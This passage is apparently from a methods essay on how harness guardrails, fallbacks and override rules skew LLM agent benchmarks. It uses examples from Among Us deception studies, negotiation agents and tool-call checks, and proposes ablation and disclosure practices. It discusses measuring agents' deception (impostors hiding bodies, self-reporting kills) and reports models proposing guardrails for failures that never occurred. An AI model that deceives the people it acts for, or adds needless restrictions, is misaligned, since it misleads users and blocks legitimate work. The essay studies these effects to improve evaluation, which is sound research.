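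*Legal Is Not Good* had a similar failure. During one batch, the account that paid for a model's calls ran out of credit, and the referee program played "end turn" for each failed decision. The researchers declared the batch invalid and reran all of it. The benchmark now stops a batch at the first payment error and does not record that game. Discarding these games is easy to justify because an empty account is unrelated to how the model plays.

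The same batch had another cluster of failures, none of which could have changed a move. When "end turn" was the only legal move, the code still sent the model a question with one option, and the providers rejected it. The referee then substituted "end turn". In the final results, such positions made up 6.3% of one agent's decisions and 0.8% of another's. If the fault had remained, a count of failed calls would have made the first agent seem much less reliable.

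Overrides can also cluster at the moments that decide a game. The meeting rule fires only beside a body, when the crew is about to learn of a murder and perhaps vote. One override then could affect the result more than ten while players are walking between rooms, but the share of games with an override doesn't reflect that difference.

### Bounds on a win rate

Suppose the example with the 59% win rate had 100 games. The meeting rule never fired in 70 of them, and the crewmates won 35 of those. It fired at least once in the other 30, and the crewmates won 24.

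Without the rule, the crewmates would still have won 35 of the 70 untouched games. We don't know how the other 30 would have ended. The crewmates' overall win rate would have been between 35%, if they had lost all 30, and 65%, if they had won them all. The reported rate was 59%, so the rule may have raised it by up to 24 percentage points or lowered it by up to 6, and we can't tell from these results whether the rule helped them.

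Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, use similar arithmetic for agents that carry out computer tasks. They split a score into the part from runs that ended normally with a usable result and the part from all other runs, which corresponds to splitting 59 into 35 and 24. Their measure of how well a harness suits a model counts the other runs as zero. In the Among Us example, this would give the lower bound of 35%, which is cautious but does not estimate what the model would have done.

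The distance between the bounds equals the share of games with at least one override. If 2% of decisions were overridden and each game had 40 independent decisions, the bounds would be 55 points apart, too wide to support most claims about the model. The bounds cover only the games played, so for a prediction about new games, sampling error would widen the range in the example from 35–65% to roughly 26–74%, using a 95% confidence interval at each end. A worst-case recode often gives a narrower range because it keeps the other players' replies to each override, whereas these bounds allow any outcome in a game with an override.

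The calculation assumes that the untouched games would have run identically without the rule, given the same random choices by the models and the environment. This is reasonable if the code checks each proposal silently and passes it on unchanged. The assumption fails if the prompt mentions the rule, because an impostor who expects every body to trigger a meeting may kill less often. It also fails for ARIA's witness check, which takes time even when it cancels nothing, because it turns the impostor around before every attempted kill. Position tracking runs at every step, so it touches every match and the bounds run from 0% to 100%.

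### Dropping the touched games

A researcher might instead drop the 30 touched games and report 35 wins out of 70, or 50%. That would be the true rate without the rule only if the crewmates would have won 15 of the dropped games. They might well have won fewer, because the rule fires when a crewmate has failed to report a body. If they had won six, the rate would have been 41%.

The researcher has selected games by how the agents behaved. In the games that remain, crewmates either reported every body they stood beside or never came across one. Their reporting rate is therefore 100%, even if the model rarely reports bodies in general. Games with few murders are also more likely to remain, because the rule has fewer chances to apply.

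Excluding games that contain an override removes more long games than short ones, even when overrides are random. At an override rate of 2% per decision, a game with 20 decisions has a 67% chance of having no overrides, compared with 20% for a game with 80 decisions. If impostors tend to win quickly and crewmates slowly, this exclusion raises the impostors' measured win rate.

Dropping games can also change how the models rank. In *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game*, when Qwen 3.7 Max could see the board, it lost 25.5% of its scored trials through an invalid or missing command, yet still won more trials than most models. Dropping those losses would raise its win rate by about a third and leave GPT-5.5's unchanged, because GPT-5.5 had none. The benchmark counts them as losses and excludes only aborted or unfinished records. Counting them is right for a claim about which agent wins,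 because an agent that can't give a valid command does lose, but it makes the results less informative about which model understands the game better.

Overrides are less of a problem in experiments with isolated decisions. *LUDOBENCH* (2026) has models choose moves in prepared positions from the board game Ludo. It counts illegal choices before a fallback replaces them, and calculates preferences, such as how often a model captures a piece, from the legal choices alone. Excluding an illegal choice does not discard the rest of a game, but it may still bias the sample if some preferences lead to more illegal replies.

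One of its tests presents the same position twice, once with a story about an opponent who captured the player's piece and once with a neutral history. If the model failed to choose a legal move both times, a fixed fallback rule would make the same move in both cases, and the story would appear to have no effect. Using only the model's legal choices prevents this.

### Differences that disappear

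Overrides can also hide a difference between two models. Suppose crewmates run by Model X propose to report 90% of the bodies they stand beside, and crewmates run by Model Y propose to report 40%. With the meeting rule, both models score 100%.

A rule that fires only some of the time shrinks the difference. If the model reports a share *p* of bodies by itself and the rule catches a share *c* of the rest, the executed reporting rate is *p* + *c*(1 − *p*). For two models with shares *p*₁ and *p*₂, the executed difference is therefore

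(1 − *c*)(*p*₁ − *p*₂).

If the rule catches half of the missed reports, Model X scores 95% and Model Y scores 70%, so half of the difference remains.

A researcher who counted the overrides can still recover the difference missing from the results. Over 200 bodies each, the rule that catches everything fires 20 times for Model X and 120 times for Model Y. From these counts, the researcher can work out how often each model reported bodies on its own during the experiment. Those rates may not match the rates in games without the rule, because earlier forced meetings could have changed how the agents behaved later.

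An override can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose Model X always writes a readable reply and chooses a good move 70% of the time. Model Y writes a readable reply only half the time, and 60% of its readable moves are good. When a reply is unreadable, a rule-based fallback chooses the move, and 90% of the fallback's moves are good. Model Y's agent then makes good moves 75% of the time and ranks above Model X's, even though Model Y is less capable, because the fallback chooses half of that agent's moves.

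Reply failures could also affect a broader result in the study by Ahn and colleagues. In 1,152 matches among 12 models, those that won often as impostors also tended to win often as crewmates (correlation 0.71). The researchers conclude that the underlying model matters more than skill at a particular role. They may be right, but models with frequent reply failures would leave more of their play to ARIA's fallbacks in both roles. That could produce some of the correlation without any general skill at deception or detection.

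### The same rule for impostors

If the harness applied the meeting rule to every player, an impostor who found a body or had just killed someone would have to call a meeting, even if the model chose to walk away and say nothing. ARIA's non-reporting category would then be empty for any model, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the models never try to conceal a body.

The meeting rule would also create a different kind of apparent deception. Ahn and colleagues labelled 48 cases in 192 matches as "self-reporting kill", in which an impostor reports the body of a player that it or its partner has just killed and pretends to have innocently found it. Under the rule, an impostor standing beside its victim would always do this. Someone reading the executed actions would see a bold and very consistent tactic, but it would come from the programmer's rule.

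Applying the rule only to crewmates preserves the impostors' choice but tilts the game toward the crew. The crew gets more meetings in which to compare accounts, and the impostors no longer benefit from crewmates overlooking or ignoring a body. A lower impostor win rate could then reflect the extra meetings rather than poor deception. Having the same model play both sides doesn't solve this, because the rule still helps only the crew.

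Ahn and colleagues' experiments show that a harness that helps only one side can greatly affect the results. Impostors stopped killing when only they lost position tracking. In a pilot, removing it from only the crewmates caused a similar collapse on their side.

The researchers also chose the number of players with ARIA's rules already in place. They ran five pilot matches for each team size. Two impostors won all five matches against four crewmates, four matches against five crewmates, and two matches against six. The researchers chose six crewmates as the most even match. Part of that balance may come from the surveillance and emergency modules, which run only for crewmates. Without those modules, two impostors against six crewmates might no longer be a fair game.

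### Is the whole system the right unit?

It is reasonable to object that the model's behaviour without the rules may not matter, because deployed agents always have a harness. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* accordingly recommends interpreting benchmark scores as results of the model and harness together.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that a score is well defined only as a property of the agent, although people also read it as a property of the model or the benchmark. On one coding benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with one harness and 55.4% with another. The six leading models differed by only 4.9 points when they all used the first harness.

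Researchers can't correct for the harness by subtracting a fixed amount from the score. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) found that changing a coding agent's harness affected the success rate for particular pairings of model and harness, and that the direction of the effect depended on the model. It also cites a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. These harnesses differ in their prompts and tools as well as their rules, so the figures don't measure the effect of overrides, but they make it implausible that a score depends on the model alone.

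The objection is correct for claims about a whole system. If a company sells a negotiating agent whose code blocks any offer below a minimum price, its customers will use the model and the rule together, so a test should include both. The tested system may need to include other parts too. *Position* (2026), a paper on coding benchmarks, cites more than 200,000 runs in which random seeds and the allocation of computing resources changed the success rate while the model and harness stayed the same.

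Treating the model and the override code as one system doesn't justify claims about the model's strategy or deception. If the code would make any model report a body, the report can't be evidence that this model chose to. "The model deceived the crew" is still a claim about only one part of the system.

The system in the experiment is also rarely the one that people will use. Ahn and colleagues motivate their study with the risk of deception by agents that act for users. Those agents won't have ARIA's witness check or its scripted escape after a kill. If the caution came from that check, the model won't show it in a product without the check. Zhang, Xu and colleagues note that even a ranking of models in one fixed harness holds only for that harness.

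A counterfactual claim compares two complete systems that differ in one rule. It doesn't require a model without a harness, which couldn't play.

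## Ablations that show what a guardrail did

In the example of 100 Among Us games, the crewmates' win rate without the meeting rule could have been anywhere from 35% to 65%. To narrow that range, a researcher has to run an ablation, which repeats the experiment with the guardrail removed or changed. The right design depends on what the researcher wants to know about the rule.

### Turning the rule off

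The simplest ablation removes the rule and keeps the model, prompts and environment the same. When Green proposes to finish a task beside Blue's body, the environment carries out the task instead of forcing a meeting. The change in the win rate measures the rule's total effect, including whatever followed from each forced meeting.

That total may mix two effects, because a rule often gives the agent information as well as changing its action. Another arm (one version of the experiment) can separate them by putting the check results in the prompt and leaving the decision to the model. *EviACT* (2026), a system that repairs software bugs, compares enforced checks with advisory ones. In the advisory version, the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro received the check results as feedback but could go on to the next step regardless. It fixed 72.7% of 300 bugs with advisory checks and 81.0% with enforced ones.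 The model had the check results in both versions, so the gain of 8.3 percentage points came from enforcement. Measuring the value of the check results would take another arm with no checks.

The message an agent receives after a block may also affect the results. *LEANGUARD* (2026) tested a guardrail that stops tool calls forbidden by a formal policy. Agents completed 72.7% of tasks without the guardrail, 70.9% when it explained each refusal, and 68.9% when it only refused. Only the 68.9% rate differed significantly from the unguarded rate, but this doesn't prove that the two kinds of refusal differ from each other. The effect also varied by model, from a gain of 4.4 points to a loss of 6.5, so an ablation result from one model may not hold for another.

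### Logging only

In a logging-only run, the code checks the rule on every turn and records when it would have fired, but the environment still carries out the model's proposal. For Green, the log entry would be "proposed: finish task; rule would have called a meeting". This run is also the experiment's rule-off arm, so there is little reason to turn a rule off without keeping this log.

*Mind the GAP* (2026) tests tool-using agents in three modes. The first has no rules. In the second, code logs forbidden tool calls without blocking them or changing the model's prompts or tool responses. In the third, code blocks the calls and returns a refusal. The study scores each call before blocking it, and argues that the third mode therefore measures the same intent as the second. This is true up to the first refusal. After that, the model has read that a rule exists, which may affect its later calls.

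Researchers who kept full logs can sometimes see what a guardrail does without running the experiment again. *LEANGUARD* applied its policy to finished episodes that had run without a guardrail and found at least 33 forbidden calls that had gone through and changed something.

The number of firings recorded in a logging-only run may differ from the number of overrides the active rule would have made. If Green stands beside the body for five turns, the log may show five firings, but the active rule would have called a meeting on the first turn and ended the situation. A log alone also can't show what the rule would have achieved. *A Stackelberg Framework for Resource-Aware LLM Agents* (2026) logs what its controller would have recommended on each turn and whether it would have used a fallback. This log gives the fallback rate, but it can't show how many tokens the controller would save unless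 it also records actual token use.

### Removing one rule at a time

Many harnesses have several rules. Removing one at a time shows what each contributes while the others remain, which may differ from what it does alone. *MAS-Guard* reports some results for protections used alone. Attacks on its agents succeeded 27.1% of the time without protection and 26.4% with only the fixed checks on routing, format and permissions. A separate guard around each agent cut the rate to 7.8%, and adding model-run checks on the content of messages cut it to 5.1%. The fixed checks did little alone, but we can't infer from this what removing them from the complete system would do.

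Rules that do similar things can hide each other's effects. Suppose one Among Us rule makes a crewmate call a meeting when it stands beside a body, and another makes it press the emergency button when its memory mentions an unreported body. Crewmates win 59% of games with both rules, 57% without the first, 58% without the second, and 41% without either. Someone who only removed one rule at a time would conclude that neither mattered much.

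The number of on-off combinations doubles with each added rule, from four for two rules to 1,024 for ten. A researcher who can't run them all could at least keep the format repairs, remove all the strategy rules at once, and then restore them one by one.

### Changing the default

Turning off a default may leave the environment with no move to carry out, but the researcher can rerun the games with a different default. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, the researcher could count unreadable replies as defection in one arm and cooperation in the other. A conclusion that holds in both arms doesn't depend much on the default. Unlike a worst-case recode, a rerun lets the other player react to the new move.

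*From Prompts to Contracts* (2026) compared two ways of handling failed replies from a business assistant, using the same scenarios and model (Claude Sonnet 4). In one arm, code wrote a replacement answer. In the other, a filter could only remove part of the reply or refuse to answer. Neither arm let a policy violation through. The filter wrongly refused four requests and the first arm refused none, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.13). Even if it is real, the first arm avoided refusals partly because code wrote some of the answers.

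### Rules with a random chooser

Researchers can measure how much the rules achieve alone by keeping them all in place and replacing the model with a program that picks a legal action at random. The table shows invented win rates for crewmates.

| Who chooses the actions | Rules off | Rules on |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 41% | 59% |
| Random program | 15% | 52% |

With the rules on, replacing the model with random choices lowers the crew's win rate by only 7 points. Random crewmates with the rules also win more often than the model does without them. The 59% is therefore mostly evidence that the rules are good, although the model without them is clearly better than chance.

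*General Modular Harness for LLM Agents in Multi-Turn Gaming Environments* used 30 runs of random play per game as a baseline. It subtracted the average random score from the model's average and divided the result by the standard deviation of the random scores. Averaged across models and games, the result was 2.757 with the harness and 0.009 without it, so the models without the harness played about as well as the random player. The harness mainly supplied information, which a random player would ignore. If it also changed actions, a fair comparison would require changing the random player's actions in the same way.

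Rules can make a model unnecessary during play. In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) had Gemini-2.5-Flash write code that prevents illegal moves in 145 text games. With this code, Flash outperformed the larger Gemini-2.5-Pro. They then had Flash write complete playing programs for 16 one-player games. These programs chose every move without calling a model and earned a higher average reward than Gemini-2.5-Pro or GPT-5.2-High.

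A random chooser is harder to use when the players talk. It could stay silent, draw from stock sentences or use a very weak model for speech. Scripted strategies, like Andric's negotiators, are another option when random moves would never produce a sensible game.

### Matched seeds and branches

Games played with a rule and games played without it can differ by luck as well as because of the rule. Researchers can reduce this problem by using the same seeds for both sets and comparing the games in pairs. A seed is the number that starts a random number generator, so two games with the same seed can have the same roles, starting positions and tasks.

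The code needs a separate random stream for each purpose. If one stream controls everything, an extra meeting may draw a few more random numbers and change every later event. Even with careful seeding, a model hosted on a company's server may answer the same prompt differently from one call to the next. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) handled this by running each condition five times. It tested a defence on 14 tasks in three contexts, with the defence on and off, for a total of 420 runs. Because the runs used separate calls to the model, the paper describes the comparison as matched-input evidence, not as a randomised causal effect.

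Pairing also makes better use of the data. In the *EviACT* comparison, based on the majority result of three runs, the agent fixed 42 bugs only with enforced checks and 11 only with advisory ones. The other 247 bugs had the same result in both arms. If enforcement made no difference, the 53 bugs with different results should split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 42 to 11 would occur only about twice in 100,000 tries.

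A closer match is possible if the environment can save its state. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a safety benchmark for tool-using agents, compares branches that share the same history and environment up to a chosen decision, then changes only the intervention. For the meeting rule, a researcher could save the game when Green stands beside the body, then continue it several times with the forced meeting and several times with Green's own choice. The rule must stay off throughout the second set, or a later override will affect the comparison.

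Branching can replace the wide bounds in the example of 100 games with an estimate. The crewmates won 35 of the 70 games that had no override. If they win 12 of the other 30 when those games continue without the rule, their overall win rate is about 47% without the rule, compared with 59% with it.

### Games that cannot finish without the rule

Some games stall when a guardrail is off. If they stall because the model stops giving usable replies, the researcher can keep retries and format repair in both arms and remove only the rules that change strategy. If games still stall, the researcher needs to count them as a separate outcome. Suppose 20 of 100 games without the rule never finish, and the crewmates win 40 of the other 80. Their win rate is then between 40% and 60%, depending on who would have won the stalled games.

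A rule that rescues a stuck conversation could wait several turns before intervening, so that the model has a chance to recover on its own. For a fair comparison, the arms with and without the rule need the same number of turns. In a recent negotiation study, the arm without the rule gave the model no chance to recover.

### A rescue from deadlock

In *Constitutional Gating and Deterministic Recovery for Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation* (Nakatsu and Wang, 2026), a team of Gemini 2.5 Pro agents tried to arrange a sales meeting with a simulated investment executive called the Gatekeeper. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the Gatekeeper's replies, but fixed text patterns decided whether it accepted a message. Nakatsu and Wang work for AO, Inc. and OrbLabs AG, and the agents were selling OrbLabs' research service.

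The agents followed a short set of business rules, which the paper calls a constitution. One rule forbade them to follow outside links. By the third message at the latest, the Gatekeeper demanded that they open a link and sign a confidentiality agreement. The agents didn't comply, and the negotiation reached a deadlock. This happened in all 15 runs of the main scenario, which had three arms of five runs each:

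- Without recovery, the run ended when the code detected the deadlock.
- With the fixed message, the code erased the agents' conversation history and sent a 394-character message prepared in advance.
- With a model-written message, the code erased the history and asked the model for a new message. A fixed check looked for required terms, and the code sent the prepared message if any were missing.

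The agents got a meeting in none of the five runs without recovery and in all five runs with the fixed message. Fisher's exact test gives p = 2/252, or about 0.008, because only two of the 252 ways to place five successes among ten runs put all five in the same arm.

The arm with the model-written message also ended in five meetings out of five. But all five of the model's recovery messages failed the check and the code replaced them with the prepared text, so all five successes were due to the rule.

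Nakatsu and Wang could see this because the log recorded the source of each recovery message, which in this arm was always "canonical_fallback". A log with only the outcomes would have shown five out of five in both recovery arms, and a reader could reasonably have concluded that the model's own messages had resolved the deadlock as reliably as the fixed text. The paper states that the planned comparison between the two kinds of message could not be tested on the number of meetings.

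Nobody can now test how often the model's own messages would have worked, because the harness didn't save their text. The check was stricter than the Gatekeeper's test. It accepted three ways to mention overworked analysts, where the Gatekeeper accepted eight, and five ways to offer extra research capacity, where the Gatekeeper accepted seven. Some rejected messages might therefore have succeeded. In a separate call, the same model had reviewed the five messages and approved four.

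The prompt for the model-written message also left out the required offer of extra research capacity, whereas the prepared text contained every required term. Nakatsu and Wang chose not to run an arm without the check because the result would depend on which model wrote the message, but readers need that result to evaluate a claim about the model.

The fixed message was certain to produce a meeting in every run. The researchers acknowledge that they wrote it to satisfy the Gatekeeper's published test, and the Gatekeeper's code accepts any message that passes, whatever came before. The experiment confirms that the software works as intended, but the p-value adds nothing to what a reader could learn from the code. Erasing the history can't have helped in this arm, because the prepared text doesn't depend on the history and the Gatekeeper kept its own memory.

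The result without recovery is also weaker than it looks. The paper reports that the models, steering alone, escaped the deadlock in zero of five runs, but the code stopped each run at the deadlock, so the agents never got another turn. The result shows only that none of their earlier messages led to a meeting. A fair comparison would let the agents write at least one more message, with and without erasing their history, and send it unchecked.

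In an easier scenario without the compliance deadlock, the agents sometimes won meetings with messages they wrote themselves. They succeeded in none of five runs without the constitution, one of five with the constitution and a model that set the strategy, and two of five when the harness also reviewed each message and required a question mark. All three successes came from the first message. With five runs per arm, these differences could easily be due to chance.

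Single runs in May had succeeded in both versions with the constitution, but the strategist's instructions at the time contained phrases that the Gatekeeper's test accepted. The researchers removed those phrases before the October runs. They also changed the model that wrote the Gatekeeper's replies, so the drop to three successes in ten can't be attributed solely to removing the phrases.

### Checks on tool calls

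*Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares a guardrail with both a prompt and no intervention. In its 580 scenarios, agents use tools for tasks such as managing a calendar or answering a customer. Three checks examine each proposed tool call for bad arguments, a skipped required tool, and needless calls. If a check fails, the agent gets feedback and up to two more attempts before the code blocks the call and alerts a person.

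The paper calls these checks rule-based, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 carries them out, so they are not guardrails in the sense of fixed rules in code. In most cases the agent still writes the revised call.

The checks raised the overall scores of all six models, from 2.8 points for GPT-5.2 Pro to 7.7 for DeepSeek-V3.2. For every model, safety instructions in the prompt had less effect than the checks, changing scores by −0.3 to 5.5 points.

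For Claude Opus 4.5, Naik and colleagues also compared results scenario by scenario. With the checks, the agent passed 30 (19.9%) of the 151 scenarios it had failed without them and failed two (0.5%) of the 429 it had passed. Luck should turn about as many passes into failures as failures into passes, so this split is strong evidence that the checks helped, even though the paper reports no rerun without them to show how many failures might become passes by luck. This assumes that the two losses include every scenario that went from pass to fail, not just those where the guardrail wrongly blocked a call.

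It is less clear which part of the guardrail helped, because the agent received extra attempts, specific feedback and a second model's judgement. An arm with the same number of retries but a neutral message, such as "Check your tool calls and try again", would separate the extra attempts from the feedback. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the feedback, generated the scenarios and scored the results, so its feedback may have steered agents towards answers it would later mark as correct. Running the checks with a different model would test this.

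### The same rules as code and as text

*Blueprint First, Model Second* (Qiu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) gives fixed code more control. A program sets out the steps of a task, and the model handles only limited parts, such as choosing a suitable restaurant. On 1,000 travel-planning tasks, 35.56% of the system's plans met every requirement, compared with 18.00% for ATLAS, a system of cooperating agents that used the same model.

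The program did better than ATLAS mainly where its code enforced the rules. It enforced common-sense rules, such as not visiting the same restaurant twice, and broke them 11 times, whereas ATLAS broke them 275 times. It did less to enforce requirements that users stated directly, such as a budget, and violated them 336 times, compared with 265 for ATLAS.

Qiu and colleagues tested whether the program did better only because it had more rules. They added all of its rules to the prompts of three other systems and ran those systems on 100 tasks. The three systems scored 17.0, 19.0 and 24.5, compared with 37.2 for the program. The researchers conclude that enforcing the rules matters more than including them in the prompt.

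The design suits the question, but the scores don't match the calculation the researchers describe. Each score should average the share of common-sense rules and the share of user requirements that the plans met. In the main test, those shares were about 93% and 50% for the program, which average to about 71, but its reported score was 37. ATLAS averaged about 64 in the main test, but its reported score was 24.5. The 100 tasks closely matched the full set, so the choice of tasks is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the program's 12.7-point lead over the best prompted system is weak evidence for the conclusion.

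The paper also describes removing individual guards from two systems that diagnose software faults at Alibaba. One guard stopped the workflow when a memory analysis had found no usable suspects. Without it, the system received empty data and reported a memory leak that it had no evidence for. The other guard required evidence linking a crash to a particular code change. Without that guard, the system identified a nonexistent file as the cause. These removals show what kind of error each guard can prevent, but not how often the errors would occur, because Qiu and colleagues don't report how many runs they made.

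The figures from everyday use come from before-and-after comparisons, which Qiu and colleagues say are not controlled experiments. About six times a quarter, engineers had taken memory snapshots from servers that were still handling customer traffic. The number fell to zero after a guard blocked the practice. False crash reports fell from about 30% to 8% after the system gained two safeguards, so the separate effect of each is unknown.

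### Guardrails for failures that never happened

Before measuring how well a guardrail prevents a failure, a researcher should check that the failure occurs. In *Phantom Guardrails*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied language models that read records of an agent's games and propose guardrails for its harness. Each model could choose from a menu of four guardrails. One blocked a "special-rule violation", which stood for an illegal castling move. Castling is a chess move and couldn't occur in the simple board game the agent was playing.

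Five models each examined 12 sets of game records per condition, for 60 runs in each of three conditions. When the researchers planted a real violation, the models chose this guardrail in all 60 runs. When every move was legal and the games had no striking pattern, they never chose it. When every move was legal but some games happened to repeat a square, they chose it in 15 of 60 runs. In their explanations, the models suggested that the repeated moves broke a special rule, though the records marked every move as legal.

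Most of the effect came from one model, GLM-5.1, which produced 11 of the 15 cases. Two other models produced three and one, and the remaining two produced none, so the average of 25% describes none of the models well. Other patterns, such as moves along a diagonal, produced no cases in 180 further runs. The effect also disappeared when the researchers stated that the rules were complete, or stopped telling the models that they were looking at failed games.

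A common way to judge guardrails is to measure the share of games with no failure after the guardrails have acted. If every move is already legal without guardrails, this share is 100%, and adding or removing a useless guardrail doesn't change it. A score of 100% therefore doesn't show whether the harness prevented failures or had none to prevent. A rule that makes every player pass on every turn would also score 100%, since passing is always legal.

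In one test, the models could add guardrails over four rounds but never remove them. When the code accepted any change that didn't lower the score, 11 of 60 harnesses acquired the useless rule. When it accepted only changes that raised the score, two harnesses still acquired the rule, because it was added together with useful guardrails. When each new guardrail had to prevent a failure that appeared in the records, no harness acquired the useless rule, and all 60 still acquired the two guardrails they needed.

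A logging-only run allows the same check on hand-written rules. If a rule never fires, it can't have changed any actions, although it might still be worth keeping for rare failures. With no firings in 600 independent opportunities, its true firing rate could still be as high as about 0.5%. When a rule fires, someone needs to read some of those turns to see whether anything was wrong. For example, Green's decision to finish the last task would trigger the meeting rule, but it would have won the game.

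### How many games an ablation needs

Small ablations can miss large effects. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the win rates with and without a rule. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each arm needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

games. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection, called the power. For win rates of 50% and 60%, the calculation is 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.01, or 384. A slightly more exact formula gives 388, so a researcher should plan for about 390 games per arm, or 780 in total.

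| Win rates to tell apart | Games per arm |
|---|---|
| 50% and 55% | about 1,570 |
| 50% and 60% | about 390 |
| 50% and 70% | about 95 |
| 50% and 80% | about 40 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many games. The unit of analysis has to be the game, because decisions within one game affect each other. Ahn and colleagues compared 192 matches, 96 for each setting of a component, which was enough to reliably detect differences of about 20 points, but the differences they found were under 10.

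Five runs per arm can reliably detect only extreme differences. If the true win rates were 50% and 60%, Fisher's exact test would find a significant difference about 3% of the time. A result of "no significant difference" from so few runs is almost no evidence about whether the rule mattered.

Branching can greatly reduce the number of games needed to measure a rule's effect when the rule fires in few games. Suppose it fires in 20% of games, and the crewmates win 75% of those with the rule but only 25% without it. If they win about 56% of the other games, their overall win rate is 60% with the rule and 50% without it. Detecting that overall difference takes about 780 complete games. With branching, detecting the difference between 75% and 25% takes only about 20 continuations per arm, and about 100 games would supply the 20 saved positions.

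## What a paper should disclose about its guardrails

Readers can judge what a guardrail did only if they know the rule, how often it fired and what happened without it. Most of this information is already in the code and logs, and a paragraph and a small table are usually enough to report it.

### The minimum record

| What to report | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| The exact rule, its trigger and the action it inserts | Crediting the model with behaviour that the code guarantees |
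| The roles and models the rule covers | Mistaking help for one side for that side's skill |
| Whether the researchers added it before or after seeing results, and which failure prompted it | Treating a rule chosen to improve the result as a neutral repair |
| Override counts by model, role and condition | Assuming that a low average rate is low everywhere |
| Raw replies beside executed actions | Reading a parsing failure as a strategic choice |
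| What each agent was shown after an override | Treating a reaction to the code as the model's own initiative |
| Results with and without the rule | Crediting the model with the rule's effect |

*Belief-State Engine* (2026), a system for planning with incomplete information, covers the first item in a few sentences. The parser accepts only one line in a fixed form. Otherwise, the code queries the model once more with the randomness turned off and, if that fails too, plays a default that the paper names for each task. In Tiger, where an agent must work out which door hides a tiger, the default is to listen, which is often sensible, so a model could benefit from writing an unreadable reply. The researchers treat the fallback rate as a main metric so that retries can't favour their system unnoticed.

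The record should also include rules that act on the agents' simulated counterpart. For the sales negotiation described earlier, Nakatsu and Wang list which components are fixed code and which are model calls. They also report that code replaced two of the simulated executive's 105 replies with stock sentences because those replies had leaked internal markers. Without that count, a reader could not tell whether the agents were talking mostly to a model or to a script.

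Researchers often discover a problem only by running the game, so it is normal to add a guardrail after a pilot. Adding one after the main results is riskier, because they may keep whichever version supports their claim. If a paper names the failure that prompted the rule, readers can check that it occurred. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, the useless guardrail targeted a failure that had not occurred.

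A paper should report override counts relative to the total number of decisions, the total number of games and, for a rule with a narrow trigger, the number of times the trigger situation arose.

### A sample disclosure

The disclosure below and all its numbers are invented. It extends the example of 100 Among Us games to a second model. In each game, a single model plays all five players.

> When a crewmate stands beside an unreported body, the harness reports the body unless the model has already chosen to. The rule covers crewmates run by either model and never applies to impostors. In all other situations, the harness replaces an unreadable reply with "stay in the room". We added the reporting rule after ten pilot games with Model X, in which crewmates often left bodies unreported. We had seen the win rates of those games, which we exclude, and we did not change the rule afterwards. After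 an override, the harness writes "You reported the body" in the crewmate's memory and tells the other players that this crewmate reported a body. No prompt mentions the rule. The released log gives the prompt, raw reply, proposed action, executed action and provenance of every decision. To estimate the results without the rule, we replayed each affected game from its first override with the rule off.

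| Invented results, 100 games per model | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Crewmate decisions | 3,200 | 3,200 |
| Crewmate decisions beside an unreported body | 90 | 110 |
| Meetings called by the rule | 36 | 77 |
| Of these, after an unreadable reply | 3 | 9 |
| Other unreadable crewmate replies | 13 | 55 |
| Unreadable impostor replies, out of 800 | 12 | 20 |
| Games in which the rule called a meeting | 30 | 61 |
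| Crew wins in the remaining games | 35 of 70 | 17 of 39 |
| Crew wins in all games, rule on | 59 | 58 |
| Crew wins in all games, rule off | 47 | 31 |

The rule changed only 1.1% of Model X's crewmate decisions and 2.4% of Model Y's, but it changed 40% and 70% of the decisions they made beside a body. The two models seem equally good with the rule on, but Model X's crews win 16 more games with it off.

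Even without the last row, a reader could calculate the earlier bounds of 35 to 65 wins for Model X's crews and 17 to 78 for Model Y's. These ranges overlap too much for a careful reader to rank the models. The disclosure also shows that the false line "You reported the body" stayed in the crewmates' memory.

### Published checklists

Several checklists cover parts of what a paper should disclose. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which helps developers find flaws in tests of agents. It requires the task description to specify the answer format, because parsers often depend on a format the agent was never told to use. If the format is specified, Zhu and colleagues count a reply that breaks it as a true failure. This is reasonable for a test of a whole agent, but in a study of deception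 it would mix formatting errors with strategic choices.

The checklist also includes open code, evidence of how much any unavoidable flaw affects the results, and the score of a trivial agent. That score can reveal a default that is too generous. On the airline tasks of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, an agent that does nothing succeeds 38% of the time, more often than an agent based on GPT-4o. The tasks it passes are impossible by design, and the scoring only checks that the agent left the records unchanged. If a harness treated unreadable replies as no action, the agent would therefore get credit for some of these tasks.

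No item on the checklist covers how often the harness replaced an agent's action. A researcher could report this under the item on unavoidable flaws, but only if they recognised the guardrail as a flaw. Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks and found gaps in the reporting of all ten.

Guidance for simulations goes further on parsing. Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026), in *ODD+LLM*, extend the ODD protocol, a standard template for describing simulations of many interacting agents. For the model call that produces an agent's behaviour, they ask for five things about how a reply becomes an action:

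- the exact procedure that extracts the action
- the conditions that make a readable action invalid
- the number of retries, any change to the prompt, and the final fallback
- what the system does after a failure, and what the other agents observe
- the failure rate

These items cover defaults well, including what the other agents see, which researchers easily forget. But they have no separate place for a rule that replaces a readable, valid choice, such as Green's decision to finish a task. They also leave out when the researchers added a rule and the failure rate for each role. Another part of the template covers ablations.

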